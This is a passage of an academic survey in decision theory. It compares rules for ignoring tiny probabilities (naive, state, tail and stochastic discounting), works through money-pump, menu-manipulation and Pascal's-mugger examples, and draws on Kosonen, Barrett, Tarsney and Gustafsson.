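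A new batch of blue vaccine now arrives, with a risk of only 1 in a billion. To rank it above the ordinary dose, the defender must lower the threshold again, to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The clinician can then no longer ignore the risk of the ordinary dose, so she ranks it below giving no vaccine and level with the pink one. Adding a third vaccine has reversed her preference between the ordinary dose and nothing. Barrington objects that this violates Irrelevant Alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the options she already had. The reversal does no harm as long as the clinician gets her first choice, which is still the safest dose. But if the blue dose ran out and she used the same ranking to choose a substitute, she would leave her patient unvaccinated.

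A threshold could also vary with the act. Barrington tests this proposal with a man who wants to play the trumpet at night but has promised not to do so while his housemate Leonard is at home. Leonard sleeps at home on one random night in 365, and the man ignores probabilities below 1 in 350, so he feels free to play. A friend then offers him a bet that pays a billion dollars if Leonard is at home and costs a cent if he isn't. The man treats the probability that Leonard is at home as zero, so he sees the bet as a certain loss of one cent and turns it down. A defender would like him to ignore the possibility that Leonard is at home when he considers the trumpet but count it when he considers the bet.

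This works unless one act combines the two. Jimmy offers a gold trumpet or a silver one, which are equally good to play, and taking the gold one also means accepting the bet. If the man ignores the chance that Leonard is at home, gold costs a cent more than silver. If he counts it, he must include both the billion dollars and the broken promise, which Barrington values at minus infinity. The man rejects the gold trumpet either way, although taking it amounts to taking the silver one plus an excellent bet.

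The same result can arise with finite values if the bet is smaller, since a billion dollars would easily outweigh disturbing a housemate. Suppose playing is worth 10 units, waking Leonard is worth −10,000, a dollar is worth one unit, and Jimmy offers $1,000 instead of a billion. If the man ignores the chance that Leonard is at home, silver scores 10 and gold 9.99. If he counts that chance for gold alone, because gold includes a bet on it, gold scores about −14.7. Someone could therefore keep the man from playing by insisting that he accept a bet in his own favour.

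### Ignoring states instead of outcomes

All of these rules apply the threshold to outcomes, whereas state discounting applies it to states of the world. The agent evaluates her options supposing that no state with a probability below t will occur, and in Kosonen's version she breaks ties by ordinary expected utility. This handles the earlier pair of gambles, in which an agent preferred the worse one because an upgrade had moved probability into an outcome she ignored. She now ignores the same unlikely states in both gambles. The gambles have the same outcomes in all the other states, so the tie-break favours the upgraded one. Kosonen adds that state discounting captures the natural thought that an agent may ignore a tiny chance of making a difference.

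Dividing up states raises the same problem as dividing up outcomes, because any state is improbable if described in enough detail. The obvious solution is again to use utilities, and group two states together if each option under consideration gives equally good results in both. But someone who groups states this way can still ignore a chance well above their threshold. For example, a donation might have a one-in-ten chance of preventing a catastrophe, made up of ten scenarios of different severity, each with a probability of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, the donor would ignore every scenario and conclude that the donation will make no difference.

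Grouping states by utility also doesn't settle which options' utilities to use. Kosonen distinguishes three versions of the rule. Pairwise state discounting divides the states separately for each pair of options the agent compares. Set-dependent state discounting divides them once, using all the available options. Baseline state discounting compares each option separately with a status quo, such as doing nothing. Kosonen tests the first two with a random number from 1 to 100, a probability threshold of 0.02, and utility equal to the amount of money.

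| Option | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $20 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 | $10.99 |

When the agent compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 are grouped together because each option pays the same on both. Their combined probability is 0.02, which reaches the threshold, so A is worth $20 and beats B. When she compares A with C, the two numbers have to be separated because C pays $1,000 on one of them and $1 on the other. Each then has a probability of 0.01, which is below the threshold, so A's only prizes are ignored. The next table gives all the comparisons.

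| Options compared | Cells | What she ignores | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1–2 (0.02), 3–100 (0.98) | Nothing | A $20, B $10 |
| B and C | 1 (0.01), 2–100 (0.99) | Number 1 | B $10, C $1 |
| A and C | 1 (0.01), 2 (0.01), 3–100 (0.98) | Numbers 1 and 2 | C $1, A $0 |
| A, B and C | 1 (0.01), 2 (0.01), 3–100 (0.98) | Numbers 1 and 2 | B $10, C $1, A $0 |

An agent who compares options in pairs prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If all three are available, she has no best choice, because she always prefers another option to the one she picks. She is also open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave her worse off for certain. Suppose she holds A, and someone offers to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A, charging fifty cents each time. In the states she counts, each swap gains her more than fifty cents, so she accepts all three and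 ends up holding A again, $1.50 poorer. Cibinel argues that every procedure of this kind leads to either cyclical preferences like these or fanaticism. The threshold that fell with the number of outcomes led to fanaticism, since under it Pascal paid for the magic.

Pairwise state discounting can also rank two gambles differently when separate chance devices settle them. In the earlier pair of gambles, the threshold was 0.03, and the better gamble paid $100 with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01. If one random number settles both gambles, the rule ranks the better one higher. Kosonen then settles each gamble with its own coin. Each gamble pays $10 if its coin lands on one side, nothing if it lands on the other, and $100 if it lands on its edge. The chances of each prize are the same as before. But the agent now ignores every case in which either coin lands on its edge, and in the remaining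 cases the worse gamble again scores slightly higher. A dealer could therefore change the agent's choice by using two coins instead of one random number.

### Choosing the menu

Set-dependent state discounting avoids a cycle within any one menu, since the agent divides the states only once. But in the last row of the table, adding an option she doesn't take makes her give up $10 in expected value. She chooses A when only A and B are available, but B when C is also available. Adding C only separates number 1 from number 2, without changing what A or B would pay her.

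Kosonen points out that this breaks two principles of consistent choice. Under Contraction Consistency, an option that is acceptable on a menu stays acceptable when other options are removed, but B is the right choice from all three options and the wrong one once C is removed. Under Strong Expansion Consistency, if one option is acceptable on a menu that also contains a second, it must be acceptable on any expanded version of that menu where the second is acceptable. A is acceptable on the menu of A and B, but it is not acceptable on the menu of all three, even though B is.

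Some effects of this kind are reasonable. Mamou recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness takes a small apple over a big one. Taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one, so the menu changes what taking it means. The same reasoning doesn't justify treating A as two different outcomes depending on whether C is available, because the agent cares only about money and C doesn't change how much she gets from A. Filipović describes a similar case, an investor who wants only a high return but ranks the shares of three carmakers in a circle, depending on which two he is comparing. If differences like these were good reasons to divide an outcome, no pattern of preferences would be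 inconsistent.

Whoever controls the menu can therefore control the choice. Suppose A is always available. Someone who wants the agent to choose A adds only B, someone who wants her to choose C adds only C, and someone who wants her to choose B adds both. The extra option can be almost worthless. If C is replaced by a ticket that pays one cent on number 1 and nothing otherwise, numbers 1 and 2 are still treated separately, and she still switches from A to B.

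The same method can make an agent ignore a large danger even if no one changes the dangerous option. Suppose she loses 1,000 units from an option on the numbers 1 to 40 and gains 10 on the rest, so its expected utility is −394, while refusing is worth 0. With the threshold still at 0.02, she refuses. Someone then offers her a third option, a ticket that pays one cent on number 1, two cents on number 2, and so on up to forty cents on number 40, with nothing on higher numbers. She now has to treat the first forty numbers separately, because the ticket pays a different amount on each. Each has a probability of 0.01, so she ignores all forty and accepts the dangerous option, which she now values at 10.

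Pairwise comparison doesn't fully protect her from the ticket, because adding it as an option creates another circle in her preferences. She still prefers refusing to the dangerous option. She prefers the dangerous option to the ticket, because the forty numbers separate again. But she prefers the ticket to refusing, because the two tie in the states she counts and the ticket has a slightly higher expected utility.

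The defender could tell the agent to discard frivolous options before she divides the states. That would rule out the tickets, but not option C, which has a higher expected value than B and is hardly frivolous. Kosonen gives a similar example in which every option is serious. A donor with a threshold of 2 per cent can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which will save two lives and leave a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, or fund AI safety work that cuts the chance to 3 per cent. The difference of 2 percentage points reaches her threshold, so she funds the safety work. A third charity then offers to save one life and cut the chance to 4 per cent. This splits the difference into two states of 1 percentage point each, both below her threshold, so she ignores them and gives to the malaria charity. A fundraiser for that charity could therefore win her donation by mentioning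 the third option. Kosonen finds it implausible that having more ways to reduce a catastrophic risk should make reducing it harder to justify.

Under baseline state discounting, the agent compares each option only with doing nothing, so the rest of the menu has no influence. If doing nothing pays $0 for certain, A scores $20, B scores $10 and C scores $1. Her preferences don't cycle, and neither ticket changes her view of the other options. The rule still violates dominance, because she may ignore different states for different options.

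It also gives up most of what states were supposed to add. When doing nothing has the same result in every state, only a difference in the option's own outcome can separate two states. The cells are then exactly the outcomes that individuation by preference would give her, so she ignores the same ones. The adviser with 401 cases and up to $4 in compensation can still get her to ignore his 0.4 chance of disaster.

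If the payoff from doing nothing can also be uncertain, someone can change that payoff and leave the option alone. Suppose a stranger gives the agent the forty-cent ticket before she considers the dangerous option on the numbers 1 to 40. Doing nothing now pays a different amount on each of those numbers, so she has to separate them, and she accepts the dangerous option. She could resist by grouping states by the difference the option makes, which is a loss of 1,000 on all forty numbers. The stranger would then have to attach the cents to the dangerous option itself, which would cost him about eight cents on average.

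## Rules that rank outcomes and cut off the extremes

The adviser can exploit state discounting in much the same way as outcome discounting, because the agent still compares each possibility with the threshold separately. The agent could instead limit the total probability she ignores. Pruss considers this for his game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and N, where each payment is improbable. With such a limit, the agent still counts most of the payments, so she plays. But Pruss points out that the limit doesn't determine which payments she should ignore. She could start with the lowest, the highest, or some in the middle.

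The order hardly matters in his game. If N is 999 and the limit is 1 per cent, she may ignore ten of the 1,001 payments. Ignoring the ten lowest raises the average payment from $499 to $504, and ignoring the ten highest lowers it to $494. The order matters far more in the mugger's offer. An agent who starts with the best outcomes ignores his promise and keeps her wallet. If she starts with the worst, she uses up her limit on part of the likely loss of the wallet, so she still counts the promise and hands the wallet over.

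### Trimming the ends or capping them

Ranking the outcomes by value settles the order. Under tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulated as a more defensible version of the threshold rule, the agent arranges an option's outcomes in a line from worst to best. Each outcome takes up a length equal to its probability, so the whole line has length one. She cuts off a length t at each end and averages the utilities along the rest. If an outcome lies across a cut, she removes only the part beyond it. As a formula:

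score(X) = 1 ÷ (1 − 2t) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from t to 1 − t

Here Q is the quantile function, so Q(p) is the utility at distance p along the line and Q(0.5) is the median. Dividing by 1 − 2t rescales the remaining probability to one, and statisticians call the result a trimmed mean. When two options tie, the agent compares their ordinary expected utilities. In Pruss's game the two cuts balance, and the score is $499. A random length of happy life between zero and one year scores half a year, although each exact length has probability zero.

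Stochastic discounting, which Kosonen sets out in two versions, reduces the size of extreme outcomes and keeps their probability. If an option's possible gains have utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from smallest to largest, the agent adds them up in steps:

u₁ × P(at least u₁) + (u₂ − u₁) × P(at least u₂) + (u₃ − u₂) × P(at least u₃) + …

She stops when the next probability falls below t. She then treats losses the same way, working down from zero, and adds the two totals. If she never stopped, the sum would be the ordinary expected utility. The earlier option has a 0.6 chance of 10 units and a 0.0005 chance of a million. With a threshold of 0.001, the chance of at least 10 units is 0.6005, which contributes 6.005. The step up to a million has a probability of only 0.0005, so she stops there and in effect treats the million as another 10.

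Pruss's own proposal also caps the extremes. With a threshold of ε, he finds the lowest utility that the option has at most an ε/2 chance of exceeding, and replaces every higher utility with it. He does the same at the bottom and then calculates expected utility as usual. His caps depend only on where the outcomes lie relative to one another, whereas stochastic discounting also needs a zero point that separates gains from losses.

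All these rules give the St. Petersburg game a low value. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the game is worth $15 under stochastic discounting and $13.36 under tail discounting, close to its $13 value under naive discounting.

These rules also correct the case in which naive discounting preferred the worse of two gambles. Kosonen used a threshold of 0.03 in that case. Option A, the worse gamble, paid $10 with probability 0.50 and $100 with probability 0.01, while B paid $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02.

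| Rule | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | 5.00 ÷ 0.99 = $5.05 | 4.90 ÷ 0.98 = $5.00 |
| Stochastic discounting | 0.51 × 10 = $5.10 | 0.51 × 10 = $5.10 |
| Tail discounting | 4.80 ÷ 0.94 = $5.11 | 4.80 ÷ 0.94 = $5.11 |
| Expected utility, which breaks the ties | $6.00 | $6.90 |

Under stochastic discounting, someone who wins $100 has also won at least $10, so B's extra chance of $100 still counts towards its 0.51 chance of at least $10. Tail discounting removes 0.03 of probability from each gamble, starting with the best outcome. A loses all of its chance of $100 and 0.02 of its chance of $10, while B loses all of its chance of $100 and 0.01 of its chance of $10. This leaves both with a 0.48 chance of $10, and the tie-break favours B.

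B also wins if each gamble has its own coin, a change that misled pairwise state discounting, because these rules use only the chances of each amount. They respect a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level. The utility at each point along its line is then at least as high, so the trimmed average can't be lower, and expected utility settles any tie in its favour. (Stochastic and tail discounting do violate Independence, the axiom that if one option is better than another, a chance of it is better than the same chance of the other when everything else is equal.)

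### Why splitting no longer works

Beckstead and Thomas object that naive discounting gives "great importance to arbitrarily small differences between outcomes". Tail discounting does not, because its score depends only on how much probability lies at each level of utility. Listing a fire before noon separately from a fire after noon therefore doesn't change the score, and neither does flipping a coin fifty times after the disaster.

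Now suppose the adviser makes real changes, but none that alters the utility of any outcome by more than d. Write Q′ for the new quantile function. At every point p along the line,

Q(p) − d ≤ Q′(p) ≤ Q(p) + d

If each number in an average moves by at most d, the average also moves by at most d, and so does the score. The same limit holds for stochastic discounting and Pruss's rule, because their caps also move by at most d. An adviser who makes small changes to one option can therefore reverse a choice only if the scores were already close.

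The adviser who split a 0.4 chance of losing 1,000 units into 401 cases, with up to $4 in compensation, therefore gains almost nothing. With the same threshold of 0.001, tail discounting scores the option at −393.8 before the compensation and −393.0 after it. The agent ignores only the worst case and a small part of the next, and still counts the other 399 or so. Offering her a ticket that pays a few cents doesn't help him either, because she scores each option without looking at the others.

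Bundling outcomes by description also fails, because the ranking rules don't put the agent at a disadvantage for using a finer description. She can keep dividing outcomes until each has a single utility. The magic then occupies a tiny length at the top of the line, beyond the cut. A mugger also can't lift his promise over the threshold by adding a worthless prize. The Effective Altruism Forum essay on fanaticism needed a tolerance to separate two gambles on ten million units, one with an added prize of one unit and the other with an added prize of nine million. Stochastic discounting separates them without a tolerance, valuing the first at almost nothing and the second at 12 units.

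Barrington's example of two commanders shows that a close decision can still flip. Boris risks 100 deaths with probability 0.004, while Doris risks 99 or 101 deaths, each with probability 0.002. The threshold is still 0.003, and each death counts as −100.

| Rule | Firing, for Boris | Firing, for Doris |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −30.04 | −30.04 |
| Stochastic discounting | −30.04 | −29.64 |
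| Tail discounting | −0.07 | 0.03 |

Under tail discounting, Doris fires and Boris doesn't. Their scores differ by only a tenth of a unit, so the argument above holds. Both scores are close to zero because tail discounting removes 0.003 of a danger whose total probability is 0.004. Stochastic discounting keeps the whole 0.004 but treats 101 deaths as 99, and neither commander fires. For dangers slightly above the threshold, capping the worst outcomes seems clearly better than trimming them.

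An adviser who can change the facts substantially can also make a harm rarer and larger. Suppose he replaces the 0.4 chance of losing 1,000 units with a 0.0008 chance of losing 500,000. The expected loss is still 400, but the probability of the loss is now below the threshold of 0.001, so the option scores about 10 under both rules. A defender of the threshold could accept this, since the rule is meant to ignore improbable disasters. At least the adviser can't hide more than a t chance of harm this way, whereas under naive discounting Doris could ignore a 90 per cent chance of killing people.

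### Final outcomes or gains from a baseline

Stochastic discounting treats gains and losses separately, so the agent has to decide where gains begin. In what Kosonen calls the absolutist version, the agent ranks the total amounts of utility she could end up with, measured from an objective neutral level. In the baseline version, she ranks the changes an option makes to the status quo.

Kosonen shows how the baseline and absolutist versions differ, using a threshold of 0.02 and money worth its face value. Option A loses $1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains $10. Option B gains $1 for certain. An agent with no money ignores the loss under either version, so A scores $9.90 and she prefers it to B. If she already has $2,000, she still prefers A on the baseline version. On the absolutist version, A guarantees her a total of at least $1,000, with a 0.99 chance of $1,010 more, so it scores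 $1,999.90. B scores $2,001, so she chooses B.

A dealer could exploit this. If the agent has no money and follows the absolutist version, he can switch her choice from A to B by first giving her $1,000 to keep either way. If she hasn't settled on a version, he can influence her without giving her anything, by asking her to think about her total wealth when he wants her to be careful and about her winnings when he doesn't. Kosonen adds that an altruist who counts past value could change her mind about a present risk after learning that history went better than she thought, because even a large loss would then leave the total above zero.

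Tail discounting avoids this problem because it has no zero point. It trims the $1,000 loss in either case, so A beats B by 10 to 1 for the poor agent and by 2,010 to 2,001 for the rich one. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome doesn't change their order, but adding a background gamble can change it.

### A background chance of something vast

The agent ignores the mugger's promise because she has almost no chance of ending up with anything so good. If she has a reasonable chance of an equally good outcome for some unrelated reason, the rule no longer excludes the promised outcome. Kosonen gives the example of someone who assigns a non-negligible probability to going to Heaven. On the absolutist version of stochastic discounting, such a person would rarely ignore a small probability of any gain.

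*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes a donor who can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. Tail discounting with any plausible threshold favours saving the 1,000. Barrett then adds a 0.01 chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever the donor does, in which case the research adds nothing.

| Donation | Neither succeeds (almost 0.99) | Research succeeds (1 in 10¹⁸) | Vast future happens anyway (0.01) |
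|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10²⁷ + 1,000 |
| Research | 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

If the donor funds the research, she now has more than a 0.01 chance of seeing 10²⁷ lives. With a threshold of 0.001, she trims the same amount from the top of both lines, which is too little to remove that outcome. The research still adds a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of the vast future. That added chance is worth a billion lives, so she funds the research.

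How far a mugger can exploit this depends on how good an outcome the agent can hope for without him. Under tail discounting or the absolutist version, his promise is worth roughly its probability times the highest utility she has at least a t chance of reaching anyway. Promising more than that doesn't help him. Pascal gave the magic a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion and valued his wallet at one happy day, so he would pay only if he already had at least a t chance of more than 10 quadrillion happy days. That is a lot for a person who cares only about himself and doesn't expect an afterlife. But eight billion people who live happily for 10,000 years enjoy about 29 quadrillion happy days. An altruist who thinks humanity is equally likely to flourish for that long or to die out now would value the mugger's offer at about a day and a half, and pay. So the mugger may do better to persuade his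 victim that humanity could flourish than to claim greater powers.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that in nearly every practical case, the large payoff has some background chance of happening whatever the agent does. In the simplest long shot, an agent chooses between one unit for certain and a two-in-a-million chance of a million units. Tail discounting ranks the sure unit higher. Now suppose she already has about an even chance of the million units. One option adds a unit to whatever happens and leaves the chance of the million at 0.499999, while the other adds nothing and raises the chance to 0.500001. Tail discounting ranks the second option higher, as expected utility theory does. Tarsney compares this to voting, where a candidate already has some chance of winning, and to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. If he is right, tail discounting changes few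 of the decisions that made people worry about tiny probabilities.

The donor could instead apply the rule to the difference she makes. Barrett calls this "difference-making discounting" and finds it the most attractive version, though his defence of ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't depend on it. In each state, the donor subtracts what would have happened anyway, and she then trims the extremes of the differences. The research has only a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of making a vast difference, so she again ignores that chance and gives to the charity. Tarsney objects to focusing on differences, because what ultimately matters is how well things turn out.

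This objection has force because the rule can now rank one option above another that is better in the ordinary sense. An example based on Barrett's work has five equally likely states, in which the background already contains 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives. The numbers are unrealistic but make the pattern easy to see.

| Lives in each state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
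| Background plus one life for certain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Background plus a 0.2 chance of 1,000 lives | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With a threshold of 0.25, an agent who looks at differences ignores the 1,000 lives and takes the one life for certain. But overall, both options give a 0.2 chance each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives. The remaining 0.2 chance is of 5 lives under her option and 1,000 under the other, so she has chosen a stochastically dominated option. Kosonen considers a filter that removes dominated options before any discounting, but finds it ad hoc. In this case the filter would also force the agent to take the chance of 1,000 lives, so a suitable background could still bring fanaticism back.

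Barrett replies that critics of discounting face a similar conflict. Tail discounting violates separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options should not change which is better. Difference-making discounting keeps separability but violates stochastic dominance. Barrett, following Jeffrey Sanford Russell, argues that nobody can keep both principles if value has no upper limit. In one example, a pointer is equally likely to land left or right. A gamble called Leftie saves 2 lives if it lands left, and otherwise 4, 8, 16 and so on, depending on how many coin flips it takes to get heads. Rightie has the two sides reversed. Both give the same chances of saving each number of lives, so they are equally good by stochastic dominance. If a copy of Leftie is added to each, the pair of Lefties saves 4, 8, 16 and so on, while Rightie plus Leftie saves 6, 10, 18 and so on with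 the same probabilities. The mixed pair is therefore better by stochastic dominance, but separability implies that the two pairs are equally good.

This shows that violating one of the principles can't by itself refute a theory. But the conflict doesn't affect all the theories equally. Expected utility theory faces it only in games like St. Petersburg, whose expected value is infinite. Tail discounting violates separability in the donor's choice, which has three states and finite payoffs, and difference-making discounting violates dominance in a case with five states.

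### Fanatical verdicts or circular preferences

Cibinel's dilemma between fanatical verdicts and circular preferences starts from lotteries like Pruss's game, in which every outcome is improbable but, intuitively, the agent shouldn't ignore any of them. According to Cibinel, neither tail discounting nor letting the threshold vary with the context avoids the dilemma.

The donor who funds the research because of a background chance illustrates the fanatical side, and Barrett credits that objection to Kosonen and Cibinel. Tarsney, whose argument is meant to unify Cibinel's with related results, proves that avoiding every such verdict leads to circular preferences. His agent always prefers some fixed improvement to a small enough shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is. Suppose the improvement is one happy day and the agent ignores shifts of one in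 a thousand. A random number from 1 to 1,000 will decide how many happy days she gets, and a dealer offers her a thousand trades. Each trade adds one day to the payoff for every number, then subtracts 1,001 days from the payoff for a single number, a different one each time. The last column of the table gives the tail-discounting scores with a threshold of 0.002.

| Trades accepted | Days she gets | Score |
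|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 on every number | 1,001 |
| 1 | 1 on number 1, 1,002 on the rest | 1,002 |
| 2 | 2 on numbers 1 and 2, 1,003 on the rest | 1,003 |
| 3 | 3 on numbers 1 to 3, 1,004 on the rest | 1,002.995 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 on every number | 1,000 |

If she judges each trade by how it changes what she currently holds, she sees a 0.999 chance of gaining a day and ignores the 0.001 chance of losing 1,000 days. She accepts every trade and ends up with 1,000 days for certain, one fewer than she started with. She would then prefer her original holding, so her preferences form a cycle.

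An agent who applies tail discounting to her final outcomes stops after two trades, because a third would bring the total probability of a very short life to 0.003, which is above her threshold. This is sensible, but it means she turns down an almost certain extra day to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance that she would ignore on its own. She avoids the circle by giving up the general policy of ignoring small shifts in probability.

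Difference-making discounting gives her the same protection if she always measures differences from her original holding. The dealer therefore has to persuade her after each trade that her current holding is the new status quo. At Buffon's threshold, about 10,000 trades would be enough, which would take less than three hours at one trade per second. Tarsney notes that an agent who ignores only differences smaller than 1 in 10¹⁵ need not have a circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, and at the same speed those trades would take more than 30 million years. A very low threshold thus makes this money pump impractical, although the preferences behind it are still inconsistent.

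Cibinel concludes that without a general framework to justify discounting, we must either accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or doubt that any theory of rational choice is viable. Tarsney recommends a position between fanaticism and its opposite that allows an agent to have no preference between a sure good and a tiny chance of a vastly greater one, without regarding them as equally good. Pascal could then presumably keep his wallet without being irrational, but the theory would no longer imply that he should.

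## Placing a bad gamble inside a larger lottery

Rules that rank outcomes apply to an option's whole range of results, so an adviser can't get a danger ignored by dividing it into pieces. But he can make the danger less likely by offering a dangerous gamble as the prize in a lottery. If the gamble has an even chance of ruin and the agent has a one in fifty chance of winning it, her chance of ruin is only 1 per cent. She may then ignore a risk that she would refuse if offered the gamble directly.

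Expected utility theory prevents this through the Independence axiom. Write XpZ for a lottery that gives prospect X with probability p and prospect Z otherwise. The axiom is then:

If X is better than Y, then XpZ is better than YpZ, for every p above 0 and up to 1.

The chance of getting Z is the same on both sides, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. Kosonen shows that this axiom can be badly violated by both tail discounting, which cuts off the extremes, and stochastic discounting, which caps them. In her example, money is worth its face value. Prospect A gives nothing for certain, B gives an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000, and C gives $1 for certain. Both rules rank A far above B.

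Suppose someone draws a random number from 1 to 100. The agent gets C on numbers 3 to 100. On 1 or 2, she gets A if she chose the first mixture and B if she chose the second. The threshold is 0.02 for stochastic discounting and 0.01 for tail discounting.

| Mixture | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 | Stochastic score | Tail score | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | $0 | $0 | $1 | $0.98 | $0.99 | $0.98 |
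| B with C | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | $0.99 | $1.00 | −$9,999.01 |

Both rules now favour the mixture that contains B. That mixture costs the agent a million dollars on number 1 and earns her an extra dollar on number 2, which is equally likely. Stochastic discounting counts the dollar because it adds to the 0.98 chance of a dollar that she already has. It ignores the million-dollar loss because no other outcome in the mixture is as bad. She would make the same choice if number 1 cost her a trillion dollars, because the size of the loss doesn't affect the calculation.

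If a gamble carries a harm with probability r, and a larger lottery yields that gamble with probability p, then the harm has probability r × p in the lottery. This is below a threshold t whenever p is less than t/r. Going back to an earlier version of the rule wouldn't help, because Kosonen shows that naive discounting and state discounting also violate Independence.

### Paying for something worse in every state

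This reversal exposes the agent to a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) sets out the pump in a general form in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and Kosonen applies it to discounting. The agent starts with the mixture that contains B. She knows in advance every offer the dealer will make, and the dealer knows no more than she does about which number will come up.

Before the draw, the dealer offers to replace her mixture with an otherwise identical one that pays a cent less on every number. If she accepts, the trading ends. If she refuses and the number is 3 or higher, she collects her dollar. If she refuses and the number is 1 or 2, he tells her it is one of those two, but not which, and offers a free swap of B for A.

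The agent reasons backwards from the last choice. If she learned that the number was 1 or 2, she would face an even chance of losing a million dollars, so she would take the swap. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with the mixture that contains A, which is worth $0.98 under stochastic discounting. Accepting it would give her a 0.99 chance of 99 cents and a loss that she ignores, which is worth $0.9801, so she pays the cent. Tail discounting gives the same result, with accepting worth $0.99 and refusing worth slightly less than $0.9898.

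| What she does | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the cent | −$1,000,000.01 | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Refuses both trades | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |
| Refuses the first trade, then swaps B for A | $0 | $0 | $1 |

Whatever the number, paying leaves her a cent worse off than if she had refused both trades. Worse, she is still exposed to the million-dollar loss, because the swap she paid to avoid would have protected her from it. If the dealer had never promised the swap, she would have turned down his first offer and kept her cent.

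An agent can avoid paying the cent if her version of the rule measures gains and losses from what she already holds. Compared with the mixture containing B, the mixture containing A has a 0.01 chance of being a million dollars better and a 0.01 chance of being a dollar worse. She ignores both chances, then breaks the tie by expected utility, which favours A. But Kosonen notes that this works only if she already holds the mixture containing B. If the dealer offers it to her as something new, she still pays the cent.

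### Committing before the draw

Suppose the dealer also lets the agent decide, before the number is drawn, whether she would keep B or swap it for A. Kosonen points out that she would lock in B, because the mixture containing B scores higher than any other option. She would commit herself to an even chance of losing a million dollars when she could have avoided any risk of loss. She would also turn down free information, since she could have waited to hear whether the number was 1 or 2 before deciding.

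A defender of the threshold could answer that this begs the question. Before the draw, locking in B carries only a 0.01 chance of ruin, and anyone who accepts the threshold has agreed to ignore chances of that size. Kosonen acknowledges this reply. The reply would be more convincing if the agent ignored the outcomes on both numbers 1 and 2, but her only reason for locking in B is the extra dollar on number 2, which is as unlikely as the loss.

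The lock-in also gives other people a simple way to influence her choice. Someone who wants her to take B can ask her to commit before the draw, and someone who wants her to refuse it can wait to ask until the number is known to be 1 or 2. This works even if she knows all the probabilities and nobody misdescribes anything.

The best-known defence against money pumps is resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and keeps to it as long as nothing unexpected happens. She would plan to refuse both trades, so she would pay no fee and end up with the mixture she ranks highest. But if the number is 1 or 2, the plan requires her to keep B when she could have A for free. Kosonen objects that no reasonable view recommends this.

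Supporters of resolute choice will say that plans are meant to make people do things they would otherwise reject. Kosonen replies that this choice is unreasonable even for someone who keeps to her plans, and that the example can be made much worse. Suppose B has a 0.95 chance of the loss and a 0.05 chance of the dollar. In the mixture, the loss has probability 0.019, still below the stochastic threshold of 0.02, and the chance of a dollar is 0.981 instead of 0.98. A resolute agent would therefore plan to keep B even though it would almost certainly ruin her.

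Resolute choice is easier to accept for other people who violate Independence. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing. A plan might commit this person to gambling on the $3 million when he could have had the sure million. That is bold, but many people could accept it for the sake of a good plan, whereas few could accept keeping B.

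Gustafsson thinks resolute choice fails as a defence whatever the agent prefers. If she still prefers A when the time comes, following the plan means acting against everything she then cares about. If she changes her preferences to suit the plan, she has abandoned the ones that the money pump was meant to discredit. She might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake, so that "B as planned" and "B" count as different outcomes. Gustafsson answers that having adopted a plan gives her no reason to follow it. This reply is more contestable, since many people think a past commitment gives some reason to keep it. Kosonen's objection applies either way, because even someone who values commitments highly would hardly accept near-certain ruin to honour one.

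### Other ways to avoid the fee

An agent who never looked ahead would do better in this money pump. At the first offer she would compare her mixture with the same mixture less a cent, and refuse. If the number was 1 or 2, she would then swap B for A, as someone who maximised expected utility would. But Kosonen shows that the dealer can reverse the order of the trades. The agent starts with the mixture that contains A and pays a cent to exchange it for the one that contains B, since $0.9801 is more than $0.98. If the number is 1 or 2, she then accepts the dealer's offer to swap B for A. She ends up with her original mixture, less a cent on every number. If she had looked ahead, she would have foreseen the second trade and refused the first.

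A shortsighted agent may also accept a very unlikely prize if it is offered in stages that are each likely enough to count. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is just below 0.01. A dealer offers a 0.01 chance of $10, with a loss of one cent otherwise. If the agent wins, she may exchange her $10 for a 0.01 chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise. If she wins again, she may exchange the $10,000 for a 0.01 chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise. Under stochastic discounting she accepts each gamble, because 0.01 is above the threshold. Together the gambles give her a one-in-a-million chance of winning anything, and adding more stages could make that chance arbitrarily small.

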